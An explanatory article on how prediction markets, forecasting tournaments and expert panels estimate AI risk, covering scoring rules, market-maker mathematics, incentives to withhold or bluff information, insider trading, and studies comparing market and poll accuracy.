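# Forecasting AI Risk: Strong Incentives or Shared Reasoning

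## Markets, tournaments and expert panels: how each collects and scores forecasts

Forecasting AI risk means estimating the probability of harms that artificial intelligence might cause, and of technical and political events that would make those harms more or less likely. Such harms have few precedents, so statistics on past disasters help little, and most published figures come from human judgment. Three methods collect that judgment. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers can read the price as a probability. In a forecasting tournament, called a prediction poll in research papers, people state probabilities directly and the organisers score them after the outcomes are known. An expert panel is a chosen group of people who give probabilities and reasons, usually for a fee that depends only partly on accuracy. The methods differ in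 how strongly they reward correct forecasts and how much explanation they get from forecasters. Rewarding accuracy can discourage explanation, because people who profit from knowing more than others lose that advantage when they publish what they know.

### One question, three answers

Markets, tournaments and expert panels all publish estimates of how likely AI is to cause a serious accident in the next few years, but the estimates differ.

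Manifold is a prediction market site where users write their own questions and trade on them with play money. In 2025, the price on one question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, implied a 45% chance of such an incident by the end of 2027 and 71% by the end of 2030. Under the question's rules, each death counts as $10 million of damage, so a hundred deaths would be enough. No commenter argues for 71% over some other figure. Nearly all the comments are about the rules, such as whether an incident would count if terrorists built a bomb with ChatGPT's help, or if a human had approved the AI's faulty code.

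Metaculus, a forecasting site without trading, has a similar question with the same thresholds, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. The crowd forecast from 136 forecasters stood at 80%, with the middle half between 67% and 85%. The page has space for comments below the forecast.

The panel would give the official a report. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods and runs large surveys, asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a median answer of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters (people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 35% for the general public. The report also covers timing and likely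 causes. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

The panel differs most from the other two on timing. The experts saw a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives about 16%, against 80% on Metaculus for roughly the same period. The 16% is a rough figure because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Some of it must come from wording, since a $5 billion outage with no deaths could settle the Metaculus question but would fall far short of the panel's threshold. Not every difference in wording favors a higher Metaculus forecast, however. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong comparing Metaculus and Manifold, notes that Metaculus excludes disasters that humans ordered or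 negligently allowed. Manifold's question-writer would count some cases of negligence, yet the Manifold price was still lower than the Metaculus forecast. The panel also answered later than the others, and its members did not choose the question, as users of both sites do.

### How a market turns trades into a price

A contract on a yes-or-no event typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) explains that a price of $0.30 corresponds to a probability of about 30%. A trader who believes the chance is 40% expects to collect 40 cents for every 30 cents spent, and so buys. Buying pushes the price up until nobody with money left thinks the contract is underpriced.

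Such exchanges usually run a continuous double auction. Buyers post the most they would pay, sellers post the least they would accept, and a trade happens whenever the two meet. Someone who buys Yes at 44 cents is in effect betting against someone who pays 56 cents for No, and the winner collects the dollar. Between trades, observers usually take the midpoint of the best buying and selling offers as the probability. On July 4, 2026, the midpoint was 44% for a contract on whether the US government would remove another major AI model from public access before the end of the year, according to Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the exchange's data. Open offers on the contract totaled only about $6,100, so one modest order could have moved the midpoint.

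That contract traded on Polymarket, an exchange that runs on cryptocurrency. Its main rival is Kalshi, which operates under US federal regulation. On both exchanges, winners take the losers' stakes, less any fees, and the exchanges themselves don't pay anyone to forecast. Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, examined both for Asterisk (2026) and found that sports betting makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, while sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% of Polymarket's. AI accounted for dozens of markets and $25 million in volume, on questions about which company would have the top model by a given date.

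A market on a harmful event can also give someone a reason to cause it. After Kalshi won approval in July 2026 for contracts on flight cancellations, critics warned that bettors might try to force an airport to shut. The company held the contracts back and later listed a narrower one (Fortune, *Kalshi tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with JFK airport wager*, 2026).

Matching buyers with sellers works badly when few people turn up, because a willing buyer may find no seller at all. For these thin markets Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed an automated market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Software offers to sell either side at any time and sets the price by a formula:

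price of Yes = e^(y/b) ÷ (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of Yes and No contracts sold so far, and b is a constant that the operator chooses. With nothing sold, the price is 50 cents. Suppose b is 100 and a trader believes the true chance is 70%. She expects to profit by buying until the price reaches 70 cents, which takes about 85 contracts. Each contract costs slightly more than the one before, and together they cost about $51. If the event happens, she collects $85 and makes a profit of $34. If not, she loses the $51. A larger b makes the price harder to move but raises the most that the operator can lose, which is b times the natural logarithm of 2, or about $69 when b is 100. The operator accepts this possible loss as a subsidy to attract traders.

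Someone must rule on the outcome of every contract, a step called resolution. At Kalshi, a staff member decides, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Holders of a cryptocurrency token settle ambiguous cases at Polymarket, and the question's author decides on Manifold. Disputes can arise even when the criteria are fixed in advance. Polymarket ruled that the rapper Cardi B had performed at a Super Bowl halftime show, where she danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone. Kalshi, with more than $47 million traded on its version of the question, read its terms more conservatively, as the law firm Steptoe describes in *It's Not on the House*. Deciding whether an AI system "caused" a power failure would be much harder.

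### How a tournament scores and combines probabilities

In a tournament, each forecaster enters a probability instead of trading at a price, may revise it as news arrives, and receives a score once the question resolves. The most common score is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The Good Judgment studies, which supply much of the evidence on forecasting skill, add the squared differences for both outcomes, Yes and No, so their scores run from 0 to 2 and a 70% forecast scores 0.18 if the event happens. Comparing Brier scores across studies therefore requires checking which scale each one uses.

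The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating their true probability. For someone who believes p and reports r, the expected score on the 0-to-1 scale is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when the report matches the belief. A forecaster who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.25 if they report 90% to look decisive.

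Plausible scoring rules can fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six, with a score equal to the probability given to whatever happened. Honest forecasters, who say 17%, would average 0.72, while those who say 5% would average 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of that same probability, gives honest forecasters the higher average. It also penalizes overconfidence severely, since moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. Hanson's market maker works on the same principle, and the trader's $34 is 100 times the improvement in log score from a 50% forecast to a 70% one.

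Metaculus bases its tournament prizes on a peer score, the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everybody else's, multiplied by 100. Each contestant's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their summed peer scores, and a negative total earns nothing. If three people finish on +100, +50 and −150, the first takes 80% of the pool and the second 20%. Elsewhere on the site, accuracy earns medals and leaderboard places. The displayed crowd forecast is a time-weighted median of individual forecasts. Metaculus hides it at first on many tournament questions because copying it would earn a decent score. Other organisers combine forecasts in more complex ways, giving extra weight to people with good records or pushing the average away from 50%.

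The Good Judgment Project, an academic team around Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, made the best-known use of the method. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) explains that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, recruited several groups to run separate tournaments on identical questions. The project won this competition. It paid its volunteers a modest flat sum for taking part. Each season it named the top 2% superforecasters and placed them in teams, whose members could share information and received a team score as well as their own. The successor company, Good Judgment Inc., sells superforecasters' predictions to clients and recruits new talent through a public site, Good Judgment Open.

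Readers can learn little about a forecaster from one score, since even a 90% forecast should fail one time in ten. Calibration is measured over many forecasts. Of all the events to which someone gave 70%, about 70% should happen. Schwarz applied this test to market prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. Calibration is necessary but easy to achieve without knowing much. Suppose that half of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another gives 90% to 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 happen. She is just as well calibrated, but her forecasts are far more informative and earn a better Brier score of 0.09.

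Forecasters can score well on rare disasters just by giving them low probabilities. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), a Metaculus question about AI cyberattacks before 2025, resolved No after the crowd gave it a 1% probability. The crowd's Brier score was 0.0001, and anyone who dismissed AI risk altogether would have scored at least as well.

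### How an expert panel works

A panel's organisers decide who answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, whose organisers drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Of the experts they invited, 339 completed at least one of the first three surveys, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panellists receive a survey of five or six questions roughly every month. When the answer is a quantity, they give a middle estimate plus a low and a high one (the 25th and 75th percentiles). They also write a rationale for each question, and the experts' rationales averaged 92 words.

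People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, had ties to 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results did not change meaningfully. That is reassuring about this difference, but weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded.

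Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey, whatever they predict. Superforecasters earn half as much. The organisers also award prizes for accuracy once questions resolve, and for the best rationales in every round. Human and AI judges mark the rationales on criteria that are kept secret to prevent gaming. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years towards the project.

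Accuracy prizes can only work for questions that resolve, and some of LEAP's questions resolve based on the panel's own opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question on whether more than half of the panellists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Panellists who answer it are predicting their colleagues' opinions as well as technology.

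Some panels have no such contest. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's views. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers collected all answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate. This helps experts answer candidly, but it also means that their public reputations don't depend on being right.

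### Three yardsticks and two separate design choices

The methods can be compared on accuracy, quality of reasoning and usefulness to policymakers. Brier scores and calibration measure accuracy. Quality of reasoning depends on whether a rationale sets out evidence and causes that another person could check. A forecast is useful to policymakers if it addresses a decision somebody has to make, arrives in time, and gives them grounds to act. A method can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, the Manifold price may prove very accurate but would still not show an official whether to spend money on power grids or hospitals.

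Organisers of a forecasting system choose its incentive strength and its level of disclosure. Incentive strength is how much a forecaster's reward changes with the accuracy of the forecast. Disclosure means making evidence or reasoning available to other forecasters or to the public. Organisers can set each independently, and existing systems combine them in quite different ways.

| System | What accuracy earns | What forecasters disclose |
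|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, Polymarket | Cash profit or loss on each contract | Trades, with no duty to give reasons |
| Manifold | Play money | Trades and optional comments |
| Metaculus | Scores, medals and, in some tournaments, prize money | Forecasts and optional comments |
| Good Judgment Project teams | Individual and team scores | Information shared with teammates |
| LEAP | Prizes on top of a flat fee | A written rationale for each question |

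The RAND Forecasting Initiative rewards accuracy and information sharing separately. Each quarter it may give awards, such as $50 gift certificates, to its most accurate forecaster, to the "best informer", who posts the most helpful comments and news links, and to its most active participant. Its professional forecasters receive a monthly payment instead.

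## Why rewarding accuracy can make forecasters withhold their reasons

Hanson's automated market maker makes it possible to calculate exactly what a trader loses by publishing evidence before betting on it.

### What publishing first costs a trader

The logarithmic market scoring rule rests on a cost function:

C(q) = b ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

Here q1 and q2 are the Yes and No contracts sold so far, and b is again the operator's constant. A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it, and the price of Yes is the rate at which C rises as q1 rises. A trader who believes the probability is r, and who buys until the price has moved from p to r, expects a profit of

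b[r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))]

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) points out that this is b times the relative entropy between the trader's belief and the market's, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the trader agrees with the price and positive otherwise, so the trader earns money only from disagreement.

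Suppose b is $100 and the price of a contract on an AI-caused power failure is 30%. An engineer has read some maintenance records and believes the chance is 60%. She buys about 125 Yes contracts for $55.96, which raises the price to 60%. If the failure happens, she makes a profit of $69.31. If not, she loses her $55.96. At her 60% estimate, her expected profit is about $19.20.

Now suppose she posts the records first. Other traders find them mostly convincing and buy until the price reaches 55%. She can still expect to make about $0.51 by moving the price from 55% to 60%. Publishing has cost her 97% of what the records were worth, and that money goes to the traders who read her post fastest. A more persuasive post would have cost her more, because she would have earned nothing if readers had moved the price all the way to 60%.

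With b raised to $10,000, trading first is worth $1,920 to her and publishing first is worth about $51. A sponsor who spends more to attract informed traders therefore also gives them more reason to keep quiet until they have traded.

### When talking pays

The engineer's interests change once she owns contracts. Suppose she had only $24 to stake. She buys about 65 contracts, which raises the price to 45%. She then posts the records, other traders push the price to 60%, and she sells her contracts back to the market maker for about $33.65, locking in a profit of $9.53. Holding the contracts until the question resolved would earn her $14.68 on average, but she might lose her whole stake, and questions about AI can take years to resolve. So a trader with little money or little patience has an incentive to publish good evidence after buying.

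She has the same incentive to publish bad evidence. Suppose she could afford all 125 contracts, and buying them has raised the price to 60%. Honest evidence that brings everyone else to 60% would not move the price. But if she can persuade them that the probability is 80%, she can sell her contracts for $84.73 and make a guaranteed profit of $28.77, more than the $19.20 she would expect from trading honestly and saying nothing.

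*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a case from PredictIt, an American political betting market. In July 2017 an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a survey showing the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The day after publication, contracts on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. Anyone who had bet against her beforehand could have sold at a profit. The people behind the poll denied that this was their aim, and the political scientist Michael McDonald, who looked into it, thought they mainly wanted to troll the press.

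This makes traders' published arguments hard to use. A reader would want to know what the writer owns and when they bought it, and most traders don't say.

### When traders reveal, wait or bluff

The engineer traded once, at a time of her choosing. Traders who can trade repeatedly have more options, and the best one depends on how their information combines with other people's. Chen and colleagues analyzed this for the logarithmic market maker. In their model, each trader receives one private signal, cares only about expected profit, and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. They also make the strong assumption that everyone knows the probabilities that connect the signals to the outcome.

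Chen and colleagues consider two cases. In one, the truth is already fixed and each trader sees a separate effect of it. Their example is a batch of products made from either good or poor materials. In the first month, 1% of the products break if the materials are good, and 10% break if they are poor. Each customer knows only whether their own product has broken. The customers' information overlaps, so each observation is worth less after someone else has traded on a similar one, and everyone wants to trade first. Chen and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium, or set of strategies from which no trader would gain by departing, is for everyone to trade immediately on their true beliefs.

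In the other case, the signals are independent pieces of information that together determine the outcome, and a trader can earn more by waiting. Suppose an AI company will release a model this month only if the model passes its safety tests and a new data center is ready. Each has a 50% chance, so the price starts at 25%. Alice learns that the model has passed. With b at $100, she expects to make $14.38 if she trades now and moves the price to 50%. Bob knows whether the data center is ready. If Alice lets him trade first, there is a 50% chance that he will raise the price to 50%, and she can then raise it to 100% and make $69.31. Otherwise, he will drop the price to zero and she will make nothing. Her expected profit from waiting is therefore $34.66.

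Bob can do the same calculation, so he may wait too. Alice could also sell contracts at first to suggest that the model had failed, then buy them back once Bob had reacted. Chen and colleagues define bluffing as betting against one's own information to profit later from the traders this misleads. They show that immediate honest trading is not an equilibrium in this second case. If trading can continue without limit, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

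Forecasters probably have reason to share what they know quickly on some questions about AI risk and to hold it back on others. Staff at several companies who notice the same flaw in similar models have overlapping information, so each has reason to report it before the others do. But a large accident may require a capable model, a careless operator and a fragile power grid. Different people know about each of these, so they have reason to wait for one another.

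Chen and colleagues suggest shrinking the profit from later trades, so that waiting costs traders money. With this discount, the price approaches the level that full information would justify at an exponential rate. Rahul Sami, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* that an organiser may not care who makes money but does need the predictions to reflect what participants know.

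The theory is less favorable to exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where one trader's gain is another's loss. Perfectly rational traders who started from the same beliefs would refuse every offer, because the person making it might know something they don't. On real exchanges, many people trade for fun or out of overconfidence, and informed traders can profit from them. But a trader who alone knows something does best by trading on it gradually, so that the price reflects it slowly.

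A price that is slow to reflect what traders know may still end up accurate. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, shows that for a broad class of contracts, which he calls separable, the price in every equilibrium converges by the close of trading to the value traders would have reached by pooling everything they knew. The release contract belongs to this class because it pays in only one combination of circumstances. Alice and Bob may wait and mislead each other for weeks, but by the close the price has to reflect what they know together, because otherwise one of them would be passing up a profit.

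Ostrovsky doesn't need the special signal patterns of the earlier work, but he does assume that traders share the same starting beliefs, know what kinds of information the others could have, and get endless chances to trade before the close. People who forecast AI risk disagree sharply in their starting beliefs, and many would also hesitate to commit to a precise probability. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* that when some traders have such imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity, separable contracts no longer guarantee that the price reflects what traders know. How much it reflects can then depend on the starting price, which an uninformed operator picks. They found the same pattern in laboratory markets.

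### Knowledge that people hold in pieces

For contracts outside the separable class, markets can fail to combine what traders know, even under ideal conditions. Ostrovsky gives an example from earlier work by John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis, adapted here to AI safety. Two AI companies each choose one of two safety standards, all four combinations are equally likely, and a contract pays if the choices match. One trader knows the first company's choice and another knows the second's. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, so neither has a reason to trade at a price of 50 cents, and neither learns anything from the other's inaction. If they told each other what they knew, both would know whether the choices match.

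More often, one person knows a fact and another knows what would follow from it. Say a tester at an AI company knows that a new model can break into industrial control software unaided (X), and a grid engineer knows that such a model could black out a city (if X, then Y). The tester may never look at a prediction market on blackouts, and the engineer, who does, doesn't know the model exists. If each leaves a comment on a forecasting site, a stranger can combine the two and conclude Y.

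In principle a market could do this too. As in the release example, each person's trade would move the price, and the other would work out what the move meant. In practice a rise of five cents might come from the tester, from a newspaper story or from a wealthy trader with poor judgment. A written sentence doesn't need to be decoded in this way. The grid engineer can also learn from it which software to fix, which even a perfectly accurate price would not show.

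### Rivalry without money

Points can create the same incentive as cash. In a Metaculus tournament, peer scores measure each forecaster against the rest. If the engineer enters one and everyone else forecasts 30%, her expected peer score from forecasting 60% is 19.2 points. If she first posts the records and the others move to 55%, her expected score falls to 0.51. The figures match those from the market because the formula is the same.

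If a forecaster is paid in cash for her own log score, regardless of how others do, posting the records behind her forecast does not lower her expected pay, because her forecast and its expected score stay the same. But she loses by informing others when her reward depends on being more accurate than they are. Rewarding a team for its shared score removes that conflict within the team.

Sempere and Lawsen looked for signs of withholding on the large forecasting sites. The ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast, with a median of 9%. On Good Judgment Open, most forecasts came with no comment. Low comment rates alone are weak evidence of withholding, because writing takes time and many people have nothing to add. However, a top-ten Metaculus forecaster reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash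 prizes, after realizing that "it's better for me not to share".

Metaculus ran into this difficulty with its AI tournament *Forecasting AI Progress*, which had a prize pool of $50,000. After the first round drew little discussion, Metaculus required each participant to post at least three comments. Such a rule can produce comments, but contestants still had reason to leave out their best ideas.

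Sempere and Lawsen also worry that if generous forecasters help selfish ones and get nothing back, the selfish ones will gradually take over the leaderboard. But they note that both sites have friendly communities that disapprove of hoarding information, and that people who post weak arguments often get useful corrections. Forecasters who don't explain themselves still reveal some information, because Good Judgment Open shows each person's probabilities. A forecast of 100% from someone with a strong record suggests private knowledge, and readers can copy it even though they can't check the reason for it.

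### Scores that reward the wrong number

Faulty scoring can distort forecasts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology set up a site called CSET-Foretell to forecast technology and security. CSET-Foretell and Good Judgment Open both used software from Cultivate Labs. The software's scoring rule averaged a forecaster's Brier scores over the time a question was open, but it mishandled questions that closed early.

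Take a question that is due to run for a year. The event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark, which would close the question at once, and otherwise it will not happen. If it happens, the forecast for those two weeks determines the entire score. If it does not, that forecast counts for only two weeks in 52. A forecaster who drops to zero after two weeks should therefore choose the opening forecast p that minimizes

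0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9(2/52)p²

Someone who believes the probability is 10% would do best to forecast 74%. The distortion grows as the dangerous period gets shorter. A 1% chance of disaster on the first day of a two-year question would justify a forecast of about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, apparently because they entered 1% as 1.) An AI catastrophe could happen this way, arriving suddenly and closing the question immediately.

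They found one question, on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's early forecasts looked too high, as the flaw would lead one to expect, but they doubted that anyone had inflated them on purpose. Good Judgment Inc. told them that it already knew of the problem and had raised it during IARPA's tournament, where other participants voted against a correction. The company's superforecasters work on a separate platform with a proper score. A simple fix is to weight each question by the share of its planned life that it stayed open, so a question that closes after 4% of its planned life carries 4% of the weight.

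Sound scoring rules can still discourage people from answering hard questions. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.04 will worsen it by giving any probability between 20% and 80%, whatever the outcome. The best way to protect that average is to skip questions on which nobody has a confident view, which are often the ones a policymaker most wants answered.

Metaculus had the opposite problem in 2021, because its points encouraged people to forecast on everything. The score was proper, but on some questions even a completely wrong forecast earned points. Critics quoted by Astral Codex Ten complained that someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would outscore someone who spent an hour on one. Metaculus' founder, Anthony Aguirre, replied that the site becomes more useful as people forecast more, and that good forecasts still earned much more than bad ones. The best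 strategy for someone making little effort was to copy the crowd's forecast, which didn't change it.

That is a better defense of the crowd forecast than of the leaderboard. Sempere and Lawsen found at least one top-ten forecaster who had done worse than the crowd on the average question. They also argue that copied forecasts make the crowd slow to react to news, because copiers seldom update them.

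Metaculus has since replaced the points with scores that include the peer score. Careless guessing now hurts forecasters by bringing their score below everyone else's. But the change also made comparison with rivals more important, so it did nothing to encourage people to share what they know.

### Prizes for finishing first

The distortion is greatest when only the winner gets paid. Suppose ten people all believe an event has a 60% chance, and the lowest Brier score on this one question takes the whole prize. If all ten report 60%, they tie and each gets a tenth. If one of them reports 61% instead and the event happens, she scores 0.1521, the others score 0.16, and she wins the whole prize. If the event doesn't happen, she gets nothing. Reporting one percentage point higher raises her expected share of the prize from 10% to 60%, but worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

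The others won't stay at 60%. Someone will report 62%, and someone else will report a low number, hoping the event doesn't happen. In one stable outcome, six people report 100% and four report 0%. Each then expects a tenth of the prize, and none can do better by switching. The average of the ten reports is still 60%, but nobody's report matches their belief, and an honest account of their reasoning would contradict the number they reported.

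*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes a forecaster who played this way and won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, to predict college basketball results. He built one model of the games and another of what his rivals would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Forecasters gain less from distorting their answers when a contest has more questions, because luck evens out. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five questions and about 30 entrants, one of whom knew the true probabilities. That forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the five answers. With about ten questions, the gain from distorting a single answer had mostly disappeared.

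Metaculus relied on this in its reply. It planned to put enough questions in each contest, probably more than 20, to make winning through extreme forecasts very unlikely. It also had a legal reason not to pay everyone in strict proportion to accuracy, since that would amount to betting. But in another of Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, with 100 entrants and 30 questions, a perfect forecaster had about a 10% chance of reaching the top five, while forecasters whose estimates strayed from the truth had about 15% each.

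Metaculus' current prize formula has no sharp cutoff, but it still rewards risk-taking because it squares each forecaster's total. If a forecaster is on course for 100 points, her squared score is 10,000. If she takes a risk that makes 150 and 50 points equally likely, her average squared score is 12,500. In a large field, that raises her expected winnings by about a quarter with no improvement in accuracy.

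Witkowski and colleagues asked whether any contest with a single prize could make honesty the best strategy in all circumstances. They proved that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can, and so they turned to lotteries. In their design for a single question, each of n forecasters wins with probability

(1/n)(1 + own score − average score of the others)

Scores here run from 0 to 1, and higher is better, as with 1 minus the Brier score. The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to one, and nobody can raise their own expected chance by misreporting. In the ten-person example, reporting 61% instead of 60% now lowers the expected chance of winning from 10% to 9.999%.

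That tiny penalty points to the design's weakness, which is that it encourages honest forecasts but gives people little reason to do any research. Someone who knew that the event would happen, and said 100% while the others said 60%, would win only 11.6% of the time. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues run a separate lottery on each one and award the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But honesty remains the best strategy only if what a forecaster learns about one question has no bearing on the others. That is hard to arrange for AI, because one surprisingly capable model could change the odds on twenty questions at once.

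Neither lottery rewards forecasters for sharing their evidence. If the well-informed forecaster published her evidence and the other nine forecasters also said 100%, her chance of winning would drop back to 10%.

### Insiders at AI companies

Employees of AI companies often have the most valuable information, such as knowledge of a failed safety test or a delayed release. If they trade on it, the price reflects some of what they know. Outsiders might see a contract rise from 20% to 60% without knowing whether the buyer had read test results, believed a rumor or wanted to mislead them. An employee who made the trade is unlikely to explain it, because the evidence could identify them.

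OpenAI fired an employee for this kind of trading. It told staff in early 2026 that the person had used confidential information on Polymarket and similar sites, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI has not said what the trades were, so it is unclear whether they concerned a model release. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. It judged by account age, trading history and bet size, so it could also have flagged lucky outsiders with new accounts.

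Prosecutors have given much more detail about a Google engineer, although his alleged bets concerned search trends, not AI. In May 2026 they accused him of making more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by using confidential data behind Google's annual "Year in Search" list. Fortune (2026) reported that he bet on the singer d4vd to be the year's most searched person when the market put the chance near zero, and bet against favorites such as Pope Leo XIV. Particle.news' *Google Engineer Charged After $1.2 Million Polymarket Wins* adds that he allegedly placed dozens of bets between October and December 2025 under the name AlphaRaccoon. If the charges are true, he had a strong incentive to keep the price wrong while he was buying.

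The charges are commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such contracts in the US, has brought a parallel civil case. According to Euronews (2026), US prosecutors had brought another prominent case of this kind just over a month earlier and are still working out how existing law applies to these platforms.

Exchanges and employers have also acted. In February 2026 Kalshi suspended an editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast and reported him to federal regulators over about $4,000 of trades on the star's videos. According to GBH (2026), this was the first time Kalshi had published the result of such an investigation. OpenAI's policies forbid staff to use confidential information for personal gain, explicitly including on prediction markets. By September, lawyers and personnel specialists were urging other employers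 to write policies and train their staff, according to Parisi's *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*.

There are good reasons for these rules, because insiders take money from other traders and may expose their employer's secrets. But the rules also keep accurate information out of prices. An employee who knows about a failed safety test and obeys the rules usually can't publish the evidence either, because it is confidential. The information may then reach neither the market nor the comments on a forecasting site.

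## Accuracy of markets and tournaments on the same questions

Traders have reasons to withhold their evidence, but a market price could still be more accurate than a tournament forecast. A fair test randomly assigns people to one method or the other and gives both groups the same questions. The Good Judgment Project ran such tests during IARPA's 2011–2015 tournament, and most of the good evidence comes from its data.

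### Markets against polls

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) followed more than 2,400 people who forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The project randomly assigned each person to a market, a poll whose members worked alone, or a poll whose members worked in teams. The markets matched buyers with sellers, as Kalshi and Polymarket do, but used play money. Traders competed on earnings and poll forecasters on Brier scores. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, teams had up to 15 members, and the comparison left out superforecasters.

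In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the combined probability. Pavel Atanasov, the lead author, wrote in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that polls had 10–20% less error than markets. The polls' advantage was largest early on in long-running questions.

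Several of the researchers had a commercial interest in the subject. Atanasov co-founded Pytho, a prediction company. Tetlock and Mellers co-founded Good Judgment Inc., which collects its forecasts by polling. Another co-author, Emile Servan-Schreiber, had earlier worked for NewsFutures, which ran prediction markets, so his interest favored markets over polls.

### How weighting improves a poll

A simple average of forecasts is less accurate than a market, but a weighted average can be more accurate. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, measured how much each step of the weighting contributes. They studied 535 traders in the tournament's third season, who had to state their own probability for an event before placing an order on it. This let the researchers compare the market's price with a poll of its own traders on 113 yes-or-no questions. Brier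 scores here are on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of traders' stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Using only the most recent 20% of statements | 0.249 |
| Also weighting people by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also pushing the average away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the price and the fully weighted beliefs | 0.210 |

Dropping old forecasts helps because a probability from October doesn't reflect November's news. A market drops them without any statistics, since its price comes from the latest trade.

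The researchers weighted people by past accuracy. They gave each person a score between 0.1 and 1 based on their record and raised it to the fourth power, so someone with a score of 0.5 counted one-sixteenth as much as the best forecaster. Markets also shift weight toward accurate people, but more slowly, as accurate traders make money and can place larger orders while inaccurate traders run out of money.

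The last step, which researchers call extremizing, is less intuitive. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%. But someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would be more confident than either of them. At 70%, the odds are 7 to 3, and two independent pieces of evidence of that strength give odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. The researchers approximate this with a formula:

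adjusted probability = p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

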